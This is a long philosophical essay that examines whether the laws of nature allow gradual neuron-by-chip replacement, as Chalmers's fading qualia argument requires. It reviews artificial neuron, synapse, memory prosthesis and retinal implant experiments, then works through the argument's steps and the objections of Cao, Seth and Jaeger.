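A computer beside the dish can show that a living cell can work with an artificial partner, but a replacement part would eventually need its own hardware. In 1991, Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built an analog chip that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex, using the physics of its transistors rather than a program. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* shows the two recordings side by side, with a scale bar of 1 volt for the chip and 100 millivolts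 for the neuron. Because of this tenfold difference in scale, the chip would not have worked if wired directly to a cell, though an interface could shrink its signal.

Mahowald and Douglas wanted to reproduce the general behavior of a type of neuron, while Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to copy individual neurons. They designed a circuit that imitates one ion channel, with adjustable settings for the voltage at which the channel opens, how fast it opens and how much current it passes. By combining several of these circuits, they could build an artificial neuron with the same mixture of channels as the real cell.

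To find the settings, they recorded from a neuron in a slice of rat hippocampus while injecting an irregular current. They adjusted the equations that describe the chip until these reproduced the first 940 milliseconds of the recording. Then they ran the equations for another 1,960 milliseconds, with only the injected current as input, and compared the predicted voltage with the recorded voltage. They did the same with a neuron from the part of the rat brain stem that controls breathing. They report 94 to 97 percent agreement across 60 patterns of current and describe the responses as nearly identical.

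That description is too generous. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the typical voltage error to the full height of the voltage swings. Since a neuron spends most of its time between spikes, a model can do well on this score without getting the spikes right. If a cell fires five times a second, and each spike is a full-height pulse lasting one millisecond, a model that is perfect between spikes but never fires would score about 93 percent.

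Abu-Hassan and colleagues also score the spikes themselves by counting how many coincide and correcting for chance. In the examples they report, the scores were 29 and 43 percent for the hippocampal neuron and 56 and 71 percent for the respiratory one. These scores are more relevant for a replacement part because other neurons would receive its spikes.

Some of the mismatch may come from the neuron's own noise. Abu-Hassan and colleagues mention that random fluctuations shift the timing of spikes when the current is steady, which is why they preferred irregular currents. But Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski showed in 1995 that neurons in slices of rat cortex reproduce many of their spikes to within about a millisecond when given the same irregular current repeatedly. Measuring how much of the error comes from the model would require comparing the living cell's responses to the same current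 across repeated trials. Without that comparison, the results support approximate equivalence for the shape of the voltage but don't establish whether the model and the neuron are statistically equivalent.

The experiment also didn't replace a neuron, because nobody connected the finished chip to the tissue. The predictions came from the chip's equations, which had closely matched the behavior of a simpler chip. The model covers only the cell body, where the researchers injected their current. In a living brain, most input arrives on the dendrites, whose calcium channels can generate their own spikes. Abu-Hassan and colleagues say a second set of circuits could represent these. The respiratory version used 139 nanowatts when firing rapidly, about 600 times a neuron's share of the brain's power, though the researchers had not tried to minimize its power use.

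*Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025) describes an artificial neuron designed to reproduce the randomness of a real neuron's firing. Clusters of silver atoms drift between two electrodes, and current flows only while they form a bridge. Because the atoms move partly at random, the device's spikes are partly random too. By adjusting the voltage, the temperature and the surrounding circuit, the researchers got one device to imitate the irregular firing of neurons in three areas of the cortex of awake macaques.

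Reproducing the right kind of irregular firing is a better goal for a replacement part than copying one particular recording. But the monkeys' neurons were responding to thousands of inputs, while the device responded to a voltage the researchers set. The device matched the statistics of the neurons' firing without having to reproduce how that firing depends on signals from other neurons.

### Sensing and releasing transmitter

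All of these devices work with voltages and currents, whereas most signals between neurons are chemical. One way around this is to connect two living cells electrically. *Organic Transistor-Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Juzekaeva and colleagues on two neurons in slices of rat cortex. The neurons had no natural connection, and the researchers linked them through a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. At first, spikes in one cell produced only small voltage changes in the other. As the researchers kept stimulating the first cell, the memristor's resistance fell, and once it had dropped to about half its initial value, the second cell fired reliably.

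An artificial synapse has carried spikes between two living neurons and strengthened with use, a simple form of learning. But it stimulated the second neuron with current rather than the neurotransmitter a natural synapse would have released.

In 2020, Scott Keene and colleagues made a synapse between living cells and an electronic device. They grew rat cells that release dopamine on top of an organic transistor. When dopamine reached the electrode, it gave up electrons, which changed how well the transistor conducted. The change lasted after the dopamine had gone, much as a synapse stays stronger after use. A living cell could thus adjust an artificial part chemically, but signals passed only from the cells to the device. The experiment also used adrenal tumor cells, which biologists often use in place of neurons because they are easy to grow and release dopamine in a similar way.

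In 2022, Ting Wang and colleagues built an artificial neuron that both senses and releases dopamine. A carbon electrode detects dopamine, and a memristor determines how strongly the device responds, depending on its past activity. The output warms a gel, which then releases dopamine. The device responded to dopamine from rat cells and released enough to activate cells of the same type. In another demonstration, its output made a mouse's leg move.

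This is the closest match so far to the transducers and effectors in Chalmers's story, and it shows that a nonliving part can exchange one transmitter with living cells in both directions. But warming a gel releases the transmitter much more slowly and less precisely than a neuron does, since a neuron releases it at thousands of separate points within a fraction of a millisecond of a spike. The gel also holds a limited supply, which someone has to refill.

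In 2025, Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron whose voltage is closer to a real neuron's than that of Mahowald and Douglas's chip. It contains a memristor made with protein filaments from bacteria. Its spikes are about a tenth of a volt high, roughly the same as a neuron's, and their energy and timing are also in the biological range. Chemicals in the surrounding fluid can change how the device fires, as neuromodulators do in a brain. When the researchers connected it to living cells, it processed the cells' electrical signals in real time without an amplifier. A replacement must also drive other cells, which the device did not do in that test.

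### Implants in people

The devices that have helped patients are much less like neurons. A memory prosthesis, for example, assists a circuit in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues built a mathematical model that predicts how cells in CA1 will fire from the firing of cells in CA3.

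They first tested it in rats that had learned to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. In 2011, they reported using a drug to suppress activity in the hippocampus, which made the rats forget. When they stimulated CA1 electrically with the pattern the model predicted, the rats' memory improved again. The device restored some function of a circuit that the drug had partly disabled, so this test had an element of replacement.

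In 2018, the group tested the model in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out from others. The researchers fitted the model to each patient's recordings, then stimulated CA1 with the predicted patterns while the patient looked at new pictures. Memory scores rose by about 35 percent over the patients' own baselines, but the device stimulated neurons rather than replacing them.

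A later study of 14 patients used a simpler method, a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category of picture. The stimulation made a noticeable difference in only about a fifth of cases, and some of those patients did worse.

Neither study removed any neurons from the circuit. The stimulation added to the activity of the patient's own cells, and each electrode affected many cells at once. A memory prosthesis also succeeds only if it changes the patient's behavior, whereas Joe's chips are supposed to leave his behavior exactly as it was. The results are evidence that a model can capture something useful about how one group of neurons drives another, but they provide little evidence about whether a device could do the job of any one cell.

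The patients used the memory prosthesis only in test sessions, but people use implants for the senses for much longer. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve of people who have lost the sensory cells in the inner ear, and some people have used them for decades. A retinal implant that Frank Holz and colleagues reported on in October 2025 is more relevant here because it stands in for photoreceptors, which are specialized neurons.

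The patients had lost the photoreceptors at the center of the retina to macular degeneration. Surgeons placed a chip two millimeters wide under the retina, where those cells had been. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector beams the image into the eye as infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns that light into a current that stimulates the next layer of living neurons. Of the 38 people who received the implant, 32 completed a year of follow-up, and 26 of those could read noticeably smaller letters than before.

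So artificial parts have worked in place of lost neurons in living people for a year, but they do only a rough version of the job. Each pixel on the chip is about a tenth of a millimeter wide and covers an area that would normally hold many photoreceptors. Photoreceptors signal by varying how much glutamate they release, whereas the chip passes current directly to the next cells. Patients see a blurred, colorless patch where they once had detailed color vision, so their behavior clearly differs from what it was with the original cells.

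### What is still missing

The table compares these devices by what each one took over.

| Device | Living tissue | What it reproduced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic neuron (Szucs and colleagues; Pinto and colleagues) | Lobster stomach circuit in a dish | Bursts; current through a gap junction | Chemical signals, branches, learning |
| Computed LP neuron (Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues) | Lobster stomach circuit in a dish | Timing of bursts; the electrical effect of inhibitory synapses | Release of transmitter, calcium signals, learning |
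| Solid-state neuron (Abu-Hassan and colleagues) | None; compared with recordings from rat slices | Shape of the cell body's voltage | Many exact spike times, active dendrites, synapses |
| Memristor synapse (Juzekaeva) | Two neurons in a slice of rat cortex | Passing on spikes; strengthening with use | Transmitter |
| Dopamine synapse (Keene) | Cultured rat cells | Sensing dopamine; a lasting change in response | Spikes, release of transmitter |
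| Dopamine neuron (Wang) | Cultured rat cells; mouse leg | Sensing and releasing dopamine; response that depends on past activity | Other transmitters, fast release at many points |
| Low-voltage neuron (Fu) | Living cells | Size, energy and timing of spikes; sensitivity to some chemicals | Release of transmitter |
| Memory prosthesis (Hampson) | Hippocampus of patients | Part of the relation between firing in two regions | The roles of individual cells |
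| Retinal implant (Holz) | Retina of patients, for a year | Passing on patterns of light | Color, fine detail, release of glutamate |

Most of the features missing from one device (last column) are present in another (third column). For example, the lobster neuron released no transmitter, but Wang's device does. The solid-state neuron had no synapses, but the memristor device is a synapse. These experiments show that the laws of nature allow nonliving parts to fire in step with living neurons, pass current to them, strengthen a connection through use, and exchange at least one transmitter.

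These separate successes do not show whether a single part can do all of this together, in the space of one cell and for many transmitters at once. Cao's argument is about that combination. In addition, none of the devices in the table releases neuropeptides or nitric oxide, supports the cells around it as a neuron does, or grows new branches.

None of these artificial neurons has been tested on the range of inputs a neuron normally receives. The lobster circuit was disconnected from the rest of the animal, and the researchers tuned their devices to the same rhythm they then used to judge them. A harder test would fix the device's settings first and then change the conditions. For example, pyloric neurons respond to many chemicals that alter the rhythm, so researchers could add one to the dish and see whether the artificial neuron changed its firing as the missing cell would have. An electronic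 neuron with no chemical sensors would fail that test unless the chemical's effects reached it through its neighbors.

The number of neurons replaced also matters. The lobster experiment took a bold step by replacing one neuron out of 14, or 7 percent of the circuit, which in a human brain would correspond to six billion cells. But replacing one neuron cannot show what a small bias shared by many devices would do. While most of the cells are still alive, they can also correct the rhythm of an inaccurate device. Once every cell had been replaced, the devices would have only one another to keep them in time. The lobster circuit is small enough that researchers could replace its neurons one by one and look for the point at which the rhythm begins to change.

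Lifelong replacement would take far longer to test. The retinal implant shows that hardware can survive in nervous tissue for a year, but its pixels do a fixed job and do not need to learn. The devices that do change with experience have done so in dishes, over the course of an experiment. Once researchers remove a neuron, they cannot observe how it would have changed over the following years, so they cannot directly check whether its replacement changes in the same way. They could only compare the animal with others that had kept their neurons, and look for differences larger than those between healthy animals.

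## Whether the argument needs a replacement that the laws of nature allow

No experiment has yet shown whether the laws of nature allow a complete replacement. Chalmers imagines one only as a thought experiment, but he draws a conclusion about the real world from it, so it matters which of the brains he imagines could exist.

### The argument in steps

Chalmers presents the fading qualia argument as a reductio, which assumes an opponent's view and derives something unacceptable from it. With the kind of possibility spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

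1. Suppose the laws of nature allow Robot, an artificial isomorph of a conscious person that has no experience.
2. If the laws allow Robot, they also allow a series of hybrids between the person and Robot. Each hybrid has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the one before, and each is a functional isomorph of the person.
3. Along that series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many steps.
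4. The laws do not allow rich experience to vanish when a chip replaces one neuron.
5. The laws do not allow a rational, conscious isomorph such as Joe to have faded experience while judging that it is vivid.
6. So the laws do not allow Robot.

Chalmers adopts Step 1, his opponent's claim, only to refute it. Step 2, which moves from Robot to the hybrids, is his own claim, and he spends little time on it. He assumes that Robot could exist, writes that "we can construct" the intermediate cases, and then describes what "we can imagine", but imagining such a series is much easier than showing that the laws of nature allow it.

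Mogensen rejects step 3. He suggests that as chips replace neurons, it becomes indeterminate whether the system still has the original vivid experience, though it never has a fainter one. Experience then does not fade, nor does it vanish at any particular replacement. This objection would apply even if engineers could build every hybrid.

Steps 4 and 5 are about the actual laws of nature, and Chalmers supports step 5 with facts about actual creatures. People's experience fades as they fall asleep, but they don't keep believing they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of color is less rich than a person's, and a dog is also worse at telling colors apart. In both cases, function declines along with experience. In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) find a similar assumption, which they call the Coherence Principle, behind Chalmers's companion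 argument about switching between two circuits. The principle is that in our world, the laws linking experience to physical states keep experience in line with cognition.

Step 6 does not imply that any machine could be conscious. That takes two more steps:

7. The laws allow an artificial isomorph of a conscious person.
8. So the laws allow a conscious artificial system.

Cao and Godfrey-Smith give reasons to doubt step 7. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* (2026) criticizes Seth for using their work against Chalmers, whose argument stops at step 6. It agrees that the longer version, which includes step 7, is more relevant to AI, but claims that objections like Cao and Godfrey-Smith's apply only to that version. That claim is slightly too strong, because if neurons depend on chemistry that chips cannot supply, the hybrids in step 2 may be impossible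 too.

### Why an imaginary series is not enough

Suppose we weakened step 2 to the claim that a series of hybrids can be described without contradiction. It would then follow that a hybrid who is wrong about all his experiences can also be described without contradiction. Chalmers already accepts this. He says that the description of Joe contains no contradiction, but that we have no reason to believe such a case could occur. The weakened argument would therefore have no unacceptable conclusion, and Robot would remain possible.

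Imagining hybrids that our laws forbid means imagining different laws, and the laws linking organization to experience might then differ too. Perhaps drowsy people in that world do believe that they are wide awake, and Joe's mistake is an ordinary one. Facts about how people fall asleep in our world could not rule this out. Chalmers's remark about Einstein applies here too, since being able to make sense of a hybrid does not show that our laws allow one.

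Chalmers therefore concludes only that the laws of our world rule out an isomorph without experience. He gives two reasons for not calling it logically impossible. Faded experience in a hybrid is at least intelligible, and his argument also relies on the observed fact that certain brains are conscious. Logic alone could not establish that fact, so it can't establish a conclusion that depends on it.

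In a note to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao remarks that we can perhaps set aside the limits set by the laws of nature if the only issue is how to analyze our mental terms. Similarly, someone who asks whether the word "clock" applies to anything that keeps time can test this by imagining a clock that runs forever without power. The laws of nature forbid such a device, but it would still count as a clock. Imagining it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know how long real clocks can run. Chalmers's question is like the engineer's, because it is about how experience depends on organization in this world.

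### If no artificial isomorph can exist

Searle describes a version of the replacement story where the chips slowly paralyze the patient or impair them in some other way. Suppose the laws of nature guarantee such an outcome. Each neuron's firing might depend on a process that only living cells can carry out and nothing else can imitate or calculate. A chip would then fire at the wrong times, whether its neighbors were neurons or other chips. A person with a few million chips would stammer, and a person with an all-silicon brain would talk nonsense.

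If the laws of nature allow no artificial isomorph, with or without experience, then Robot cannot exist and step 1 is false. This would not refute Chalmers's principle, which is a conditional, but the principle would be only vacuously true of artificial systems. Opponents who say that a silicon isomorph would have no inner life would lose their example. But step 7 would also be false, so nobody could use the argument to support machine consciousness.

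Two common reasons for doubting that silicon could be conscious therefore conflict. As Pelczar explains, Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness besides its functions, whereas Cao thinks that biology matters because nothing else can perform those functions. Someone who agrees with Block can accept that Robot would do everything a person does and still deny that he has any experience. On the strongest form of Cao's view, there could be no Robot, so its supporters cannot offer him as a counterexample to Chalmers's principle, though they may be right that silicon chips will never be conscious.

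Cao responds the same way to Blockhead, the system that runs on an enormous set of spreadsheets. She argues that functionalists need not say it has a mind, because the laws of nature would prevent anything built that way from having the right functional organization.

### If the isomorph can exist but the hybrids cannot

Suppose that chips can do everything neurons do except interact with living neurons. Suppose also that brain cells signal to one another with a certain peptide, and that the laws of nature prevent any artificial device from releasing it. In an all-silicon brain, the chips send each other numbers that stand for the peptide, and Robot talks just as the person did. But if chips replace only half of the neurons, the remaining neurons stop receiving the peptide and fire at the wrong times, and the person stammers. In this case, the laws of nature allow both the person and Robot,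 but not a hybrid that behaves as they do.

An opponent can now say that the person is conscious, that Robot is not, and that there are no intermediate beings who could be mistaken about their experience. Step 2 is false, so steps 4 and 5 don't apply to anything. The opponent has not shown that Robot lacks experience, but Chalmers's argument no longer gives them a reason to change their mind.

The fading qualia argument depends on closely spaced hybrids all the way from neurons to silicon, so a gap in the middle of the series would be enough to block it. Suppose the laws of nature allow hybrids in which up to 30 percent of the brain is silicon, and hybrids in which at least 70 percent is, but none in between. Experience could then be vivid at 30 percent and absent at 70. No hybrid would have faded experience, and no single chip would have eliminated it. Chalmers says, in answer to another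 objection, that sudden disappearance is less implausible if neighboring systems differ by a large step.

Chalmers's argument about switching circuits needs far fewer hybrids than his fading qualia argument. If a person's experience of red becomes blue somewhere between an all-neuron brain and an all-silicon one, Chalmers reasons, then two neighboring systems among those at 0, 10, 20 percent and so on must have noticeably different experiences. Nine hybrids would do, and engineers could choose regions with as little chemical exchange across their borders as possible. But Van Heuveln and colleagues object that flipping the switch only connects a different physical system, whose experience differs from the first one's, so it doesn't follow that any system experiences the change. And according to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument the stronger of the two.

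The laws of nature seem unlikely to allow Robot but forbid the hybrids. In the peptide example, engineers could attach a living cell to each chip and have the chip trigger the cell to release the peptide. The cell would serve only as an adapter, and the chip would do the rest of the neuron's work. Engineers could remove the adapters as chips replaced the last neurons. To rule out the hybrids, a law would have to prevent chips from influencing living neurons correctly by any route, including through other living cells. Researchers have found no such law, and artificial devices already influence living neurons with currents and dopamine, though only crudely.

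Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), objects to the process of replacement. Sailors can put a ship in dry dock to change its planks, but a living brain has to keep working while someone replaces its cells, and each swap takes time. He calls the idea that function continues throughout "an idealization at best". This is a problem for anyone hoping to move a living person into a machine. However, brains can survive some interruptions. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and many of these patients recover.

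The fading qualia argument does not require anyone to replace neurons in a running brain. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that the experience is supposed to fade across a sequence of systems, not within one subject's experience. Each hybrid only has to work once it exists. Only the argument about switching circuits requires a change while the brain is running.

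### Chalmers's defense of the scenario

Chalmers defends his view that replacement is at worst technologically impossible by comparing neurons with other body parts. In the mid-1990s, he pointed out that people already had prosthetic arms and legs and that prosthetic eyes were on the way, and he asked why there should not be prosthetic neurons too. He was partly right about eyes, as the retinal implant shows, but the implant restores only rough vision. A person with an artificial leg does not walk exactly as before either. Such devices therefore give only weak support to step 2, which requires parts that leave the person's behavior unchanged.

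He also suggests that the chip could work either by simulating the processes inside a neuron or by using a look-up table that pairs each input with the right output. The table would not fit in the observable universe, so that design is impossible in practice under the actual laws, even though it is easy to imagine. How easily we can imagine a design is therefore little evidence that the laws allow it. The simulation may still be possible, as long as the chip doesn't have to simulate every molecule.

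Chalmers considers whether hybrids might fail because there isn't enough room for each chip's transducers, effectors and store of chemicals. He replies that the argument "only requires isomorphism for a few seconds", so the store can be small. At the rate of 15 million transmitter molecules per second estimated earlier, ten seconds' supply dissolved at one mole per liter would fit in a sphere less than a micrometer across. The short duration also greatly reduces what a replacement part has to do. The part would not need to grow new branches, make proteins or avoid rejection by the immune system, and a slight bias in its firing rate would not have time to become noticeable. It would still need to get the timing right, respond correctly to fast chemical signals and have the right effect on electric fields.

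A hybrid whose chips cannot form lasting memories is not disposed to describe the game tomorrow as the original person would, so the reply requires Chalmers to count only what the hybrid is disposed to do during those few seconds. That seems acceptable, because Joe has already made his mistake by the time he finishes his sentence about the bright uniforms.

Chalmers also suggests imagining a larger version of the whole system, but enlarging it could weaken some chemical signals. If engineers kept the cells the same size but moved them twice as far apart, a neuron 10 micrometers from a source of nitric oxide would be 20 micrometers away. By the diffusion formula given earlier, the concentration reaching it would fall to between 12 and 43 percent of its former value, depending on how quickly the gas breaks down. Extra devices would have to make up the difference. It would be simpler to leave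 the neurons where they are and do the chips' computing outside the skull.

He doubts that a lack of room could matter to the principle, since gradual replacement would presumably still be possible between some other pairs of systems. This seems right even if physics requires the part to be larger than a neuron, because the amount of space in a human skull has no bearing on whether silicon can support experience. But an obstacle could also arise from the difference between living and artificial material, and it would be harder to dismiss as a technicality because opponents think that difference matters to consciousness.

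### Imagining what the laws forbid

Seth considers the reply that a silicon brain would be difficult to build, but that we can "just imagine" building one. He answers that it is hard to learn about our world from situations that we have good reason to think its laws forbid. He says that the zombie argument, which imagines a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness, has the same weakness. He also repeats Block's charge that the replacement argument begs the question, but *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that Block has since changed his mind.

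Seth's objection works better against the replacement argument than against the zombie argument. Chalmers doesn't think zombies could exist in our world. He argues that because they are conceivable, the physical facts do not logically guarantee consciousness. But his replacement argument requires hybrids that the laws of nature allow, so showing that those laws forbid them would defeat step 2.

Seth has not shown that the laws of nature forbid a replacement part. His reasons include the way nitric oxide spreads, the spikes that may protect neurons from damage, and the entanglement of signalling with metabolism, but these only make a part hard to build. Seth himself writes that his arguments do not disprove that silicon could support consciousness. He concludes that separating what brains do from what they are is "hard and perhaps impossible", which is weaker than the claim his objection needs.

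Could Chalmers reply that physicists reason about impossible things all the time? Textbooks describe blocks sliding down planes without friction, although no ordinary plane is like that. On a slope of 30 degrees, a sliding block accelerates at

a = g(sin 30° − μ cos 30°),

where g is 9.8 meters per second squared and μ measures the friction. With μ at 0.1, the acceleration is 4.05 meters per second squared. With μ at 0.01 it is 4.82, and without friction it is 4.90. The imaginary plane is informative because real planes approach it smoothly as the friction falls, and because physicists know what friction does.

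Engineers can reduce some obstacles to replacement, much as they can reduce friction. A chip may be too large, too hot or slightly late, but the hybrid's behavior should come closer to the original person's as these faults shrink. Nobody can check in the same way whether its experience also approaches some limit, because no instrument measures experience. The comparison with friction therefore helps Chalmers defend the claim that hybrids could behave normally, but it doesn't help him show what they would feel.

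The comparison fails if a law prevents chips and neurons from working together at all, since there would then be no series of better and better hybrids. Assuming that a scenario is physically possible can also mislead, as an example from physics shows. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that opens and closes a door between two boxes of gas, letting fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One box would become hot and the other cold without any work, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. Anyone who granted that the being could do this would have concluded that the law has exceptions. Physicists later argued that the being must eventually erase its records of the molecules, and that by Landauer's principle this gives off enough heat to preserve the second law, an effect the original scenario had left out.

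Chalmers prefers a comparison with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a device in a sealed box kills a cat if a radioactive atom decays. Quantum mechanics seems to imply that the cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. Chalmers says that every interpretation of quantum mechanics must account for this case, though it proves none of them right, and that every theory of consciousness must likewise account for fading qualia. But physicists take the cat seriously because known laws seem to allow the setup, even though nobody can isolate a cat well enough to carry it out. If the laws forbade such a box, an interpretation would not have to account for it, and neither would a theory of consciousness have to account for Joe if the laws forbade hybrids.

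### The burden of proof

Writers on both sides have tried to put the burden of proof on their opponents. Block imagined the people of China using radios to play the parts of neurons, and thought it absurd that the whole system would be conscious. He concluded that anyone who thinks organization is enough for experience has to argue for it. Chalmers is not sure this is fair, but he accepts the task. Cao reports that the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro put the burden on those who think very different physical systems can have the same mental states. Jaeger puts it on anyone who disagrees with his criticism of replacement, and challenges them to "Do the swaps!"

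Chalmers's opponent assumes in step 1 that Robot is possible, so Chalmers does not have to show it. He does have to support step 2, and a few remarks about artificial limbs are not enough. But by accepting Robot, the opponent has already granted that chips can do everything that goes on inside a brain. To reject the hybrids, the opponent needs a reason to think that chips and neurons could not work together even for a few seconds.

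Anyone who uses the argument to support machine consciousness has to defend step 7 as well. They can also try to argue for machine consciousness without replacement. In *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel presents an argument he wrote with Jeremy Pober that consciousness can arise in materials other than those of animals on Earth. The two disagree about whether the result extends to computer chips.

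People who say that replacement is impossible must also support their claim. Jaeger argues that nobody can list everything a living cell might do, so nobody can be sure a device matches it. But a device might match a neuron even if nobody could be sure that it did. Jaeger also makes the stronger claim that physical laws constrain but do not determine what living things do. If that were true, a cell might have no fixed function for a chip to copy, but he would need to show that this openness affects what a neuron does within a few seconds.

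His demand for an experiment is too strong as a test of possibility, since the laws of nature allow many things that nobody has done. But the experiment would be more useful than Chalmers suggests. Chalmers sees no point in installing a silicon circuit in his own head and flipping the switch, because he already knows that he would report no change. He can know this only if the circuit works as well as the neurons it replaces, which the experiment would test.

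## What is left of the argument if no exact replacement can exist

That experiment might always fail because the laws of nature prevent anything except a neuron from doing exactly what a neuron does. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which silicon cannot perform even a neuron's local function, perhaps because the function is uncomputable. He answers that this would not affect the argument for his principle, because there would be no silicon isomorphs and silicon systems would therefore have no bearing on whether the principle is true. He says much the same about Searle's story of chips that slowly paralyze the patient. The paralyzed patient's brain has lost its original organization, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

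### A principle with no silicon cases

This answer is correct as a matter of logic. The invariance principle is a conditional:

For any systems *x* and *y* that the laws of nature allow, if *x* is conscious and *y* is a functional isomorph of *x*, then *y* has the same kind of experience as *x*.

This conditional is false only if there is a counterexample, a pair of systems for which the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. If no pair satisfies the "if" part, there can be no counterexample, and logicians call the conditional vacuously true. For example, "every perpetual motion machine is green" and "no perpetual motion machine is green" are both vacuously true, and they don't conflict because no such machines exist.

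In the same way, if the laws of nature allow no silicon isomorph of a person, it is true both that every such isomorph is conscious and that none is. Neither statement applies to any silicon system that could exist.

The principle covers every system the laws of nature allow, including ones nobody has built. Although no silicon isomorph exists today, the principle isn't vacuous as long as one could exist, because it has implications for what that system would experience.

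Critics can therefore argue against neural replacement without disputing the principle, as Cao does in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Mogensen instead objects to Chalmers's case for the conditional and takes no stand on whether artificial isomorphs are possible.

The invariance principle would still apply to living brains. It implies, for example, that two people whose brains had the same organization would see the same red, even if some molecules in their neurons differed. But Chalmers also applies it to machines. In *The Conscious Mind*, he distinguishes external objections to machine minds, which claim that computers could never behave as people do, from internal objections, which accept that they could but deny that they would have any experience. He uses the principle to answer the internal objections, and concludes from it that being made of silicon does not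 rule out consciousness.

If silicon isomorphs are impossible, that conclusion loses its support. The principle would imply only that a silicon system would be conscious if it had an organization that no silicon system can have. Chalmers (2014) is more explicit about this dependence in *Mind Uploading*, a later essay on moving a mind into a computer. He calls it "a substantive claim" that functional isomorphs are possible, and assumes that they are in order to ask whether they would be conscious.

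### Other pairs of systems

Chalmers has a fallback if a technical obstacle, such as lack of space, prevents chips from replacing neurons. He says that gradual replacement must surely be possible between some systems. He thinks it would be arbitrary to accept the principle for only those systems, and that an objector who rejects it even for them must have some deeper objection.

Such systems exist. Living neurons steadily replace their own proteins and go on working. Engineers can also move a program piece by piece from one kind of computer to another and, if they do it properly, keep every step of the computation the same. The principle applies in both cases, but it doesn't connect the neurons to the computers. It implies that if one of the computers is conscious, so is the other, but it doesn't establish whether either is.

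If no computer can share a person's organization, no series of exact replacements can lead from a person to a computer, however many other materials it passes through. Each exact replacement preserves the organization, so the system at the end of the series would have the same organization as the person.

The fallback is more useful if silicon isomorphs are possible but hybrids of chips and neurons are not. The question is then whether the principle could hold for systems that gradual replacement can connect but fail for a person and an all-silicon brain. That would indeed be arbitrary if the only obstacle to building the hybrids were the size of the skull.

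But some regularities hold for one class of materials and fail for another. The current through a copper wire is proportional to the voltage (Ohm's law), while the current through a diode is not, because the materials differ. Someone who thinks that living chemistry contributes to experience could similarly argue that a regularity that holds for living neurons fails for artificial parts. Chalmers would call this a deeper objection, and his usual answer is the case of Joe, who would not exist if hybrids were impossible.

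### Parts made of something else

Chalmers uses silicon only as an example, so another material might work if silicon fails. He says the same reasoning extends to isomorphs of any shape, size or physical makeup, provided that one can construct a series of intermediate cases.

At least one of the materials he mentions would not preserve the person's behavior. He imagines people doing the jobs of neurons, and suggests that people of normal size could work outside the body with radio links. But a person takes about a fifth of a second to respond to a signal, while a neuron can respond within a few milliseconds. Practice wouldn't make people fast enough, because a person's response has to pass through many neurons in turn. The remaining living neurons would receive their signals far too late, so a hybrid of neurons and ordinary people could not behave as the original person did.

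Analog devices are more promising, since they can use continuous physical processes. But Seth thinks that the more a device depends on its own physics, the harder it is to carry out its function in another material. He describes work by Adrian Thompson, who configured programmable chips with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components were relative to the power supply. Others depended on room temperature, which Thompson tried to overcome by running the procedure with chips in refrigerators set to different temperatures.

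These circuits would be hard to copy in another material, as Seth says. But they also show that a nonliving device's functions can depend closely on its physical details, so this feature of neurons isn't unique to life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, argues more generally that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If that is right, engineers might give an artificial part those properties without making it alive. The part would only have to match the neuron, and nobody would have to transfer its function to a third material.

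The safest choice of replacement would be a synthetic cell, assembled by chemists from a membrane, ion channels and enzymes, that did everything a neuron does. Most of the obstacles to replacement would disappear, and Chalmers's argument could proceed as before. But many of his critics already accept the conclusion it would support. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A conscious brain of synthetic cells would show that consciousness doesn't require a brain that grew naturally, but not that a digital computer could be conscious.

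A replacement part could be a synthetic cell, a silicon chip or one of many things in between, and the less it resembled a neuron, the more the argument would establish. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel treat the ability of consciousness to occur in different materials as a matter of degree. They count two materials as substantially different if they have different basic chemical building blocks. By that standard, an artificial neuron whose proteins used unfamiliar amino acids would already be made of a substantially different material, though it would still resemble a natural neuron much more than a chip does.

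### Parts larger than a neuron

Another option is to replace a whole region at once, so that only the signals between it and the rest of the brain have to stay the same.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers mentions replacing entire brain areas with computational circuits. He also says that a grain coarser than neurons might be fine enough to determine behavior.

How coarse could it be? Read literally, his definition allows the whole brain to count as a single component, with one state *s*:

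s(t + 1) = f(s(t), x(t)) and y(t + 1) = g(s(t + 1)).

Here *x* is the input to the brain and *y* is its output, which in this version can depend on the latest state. If *s* has enough possible values, these two rules determine all of the person's behavior. Blockhead follows them too, and its state is the last spreadsheet row it used. It would then be an isomorph of the person, and the principle would imply that it is conscious. Chalmers presumably wants the inner organization to match in more detail, but his behavioral test for the right grain doesn't require this.

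Pelczar accepts the consequence and identifies beliefs, desires and intelligence with the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. He argues that they are whatever is primarily responsible for the behavior we take as evidence of a mind, and that the way the brain's motor neurons respond to what has reached its sensory neurons directly controls that behavior. He adds that evolution favored particular internal wiring mainly for its effects on behavior.

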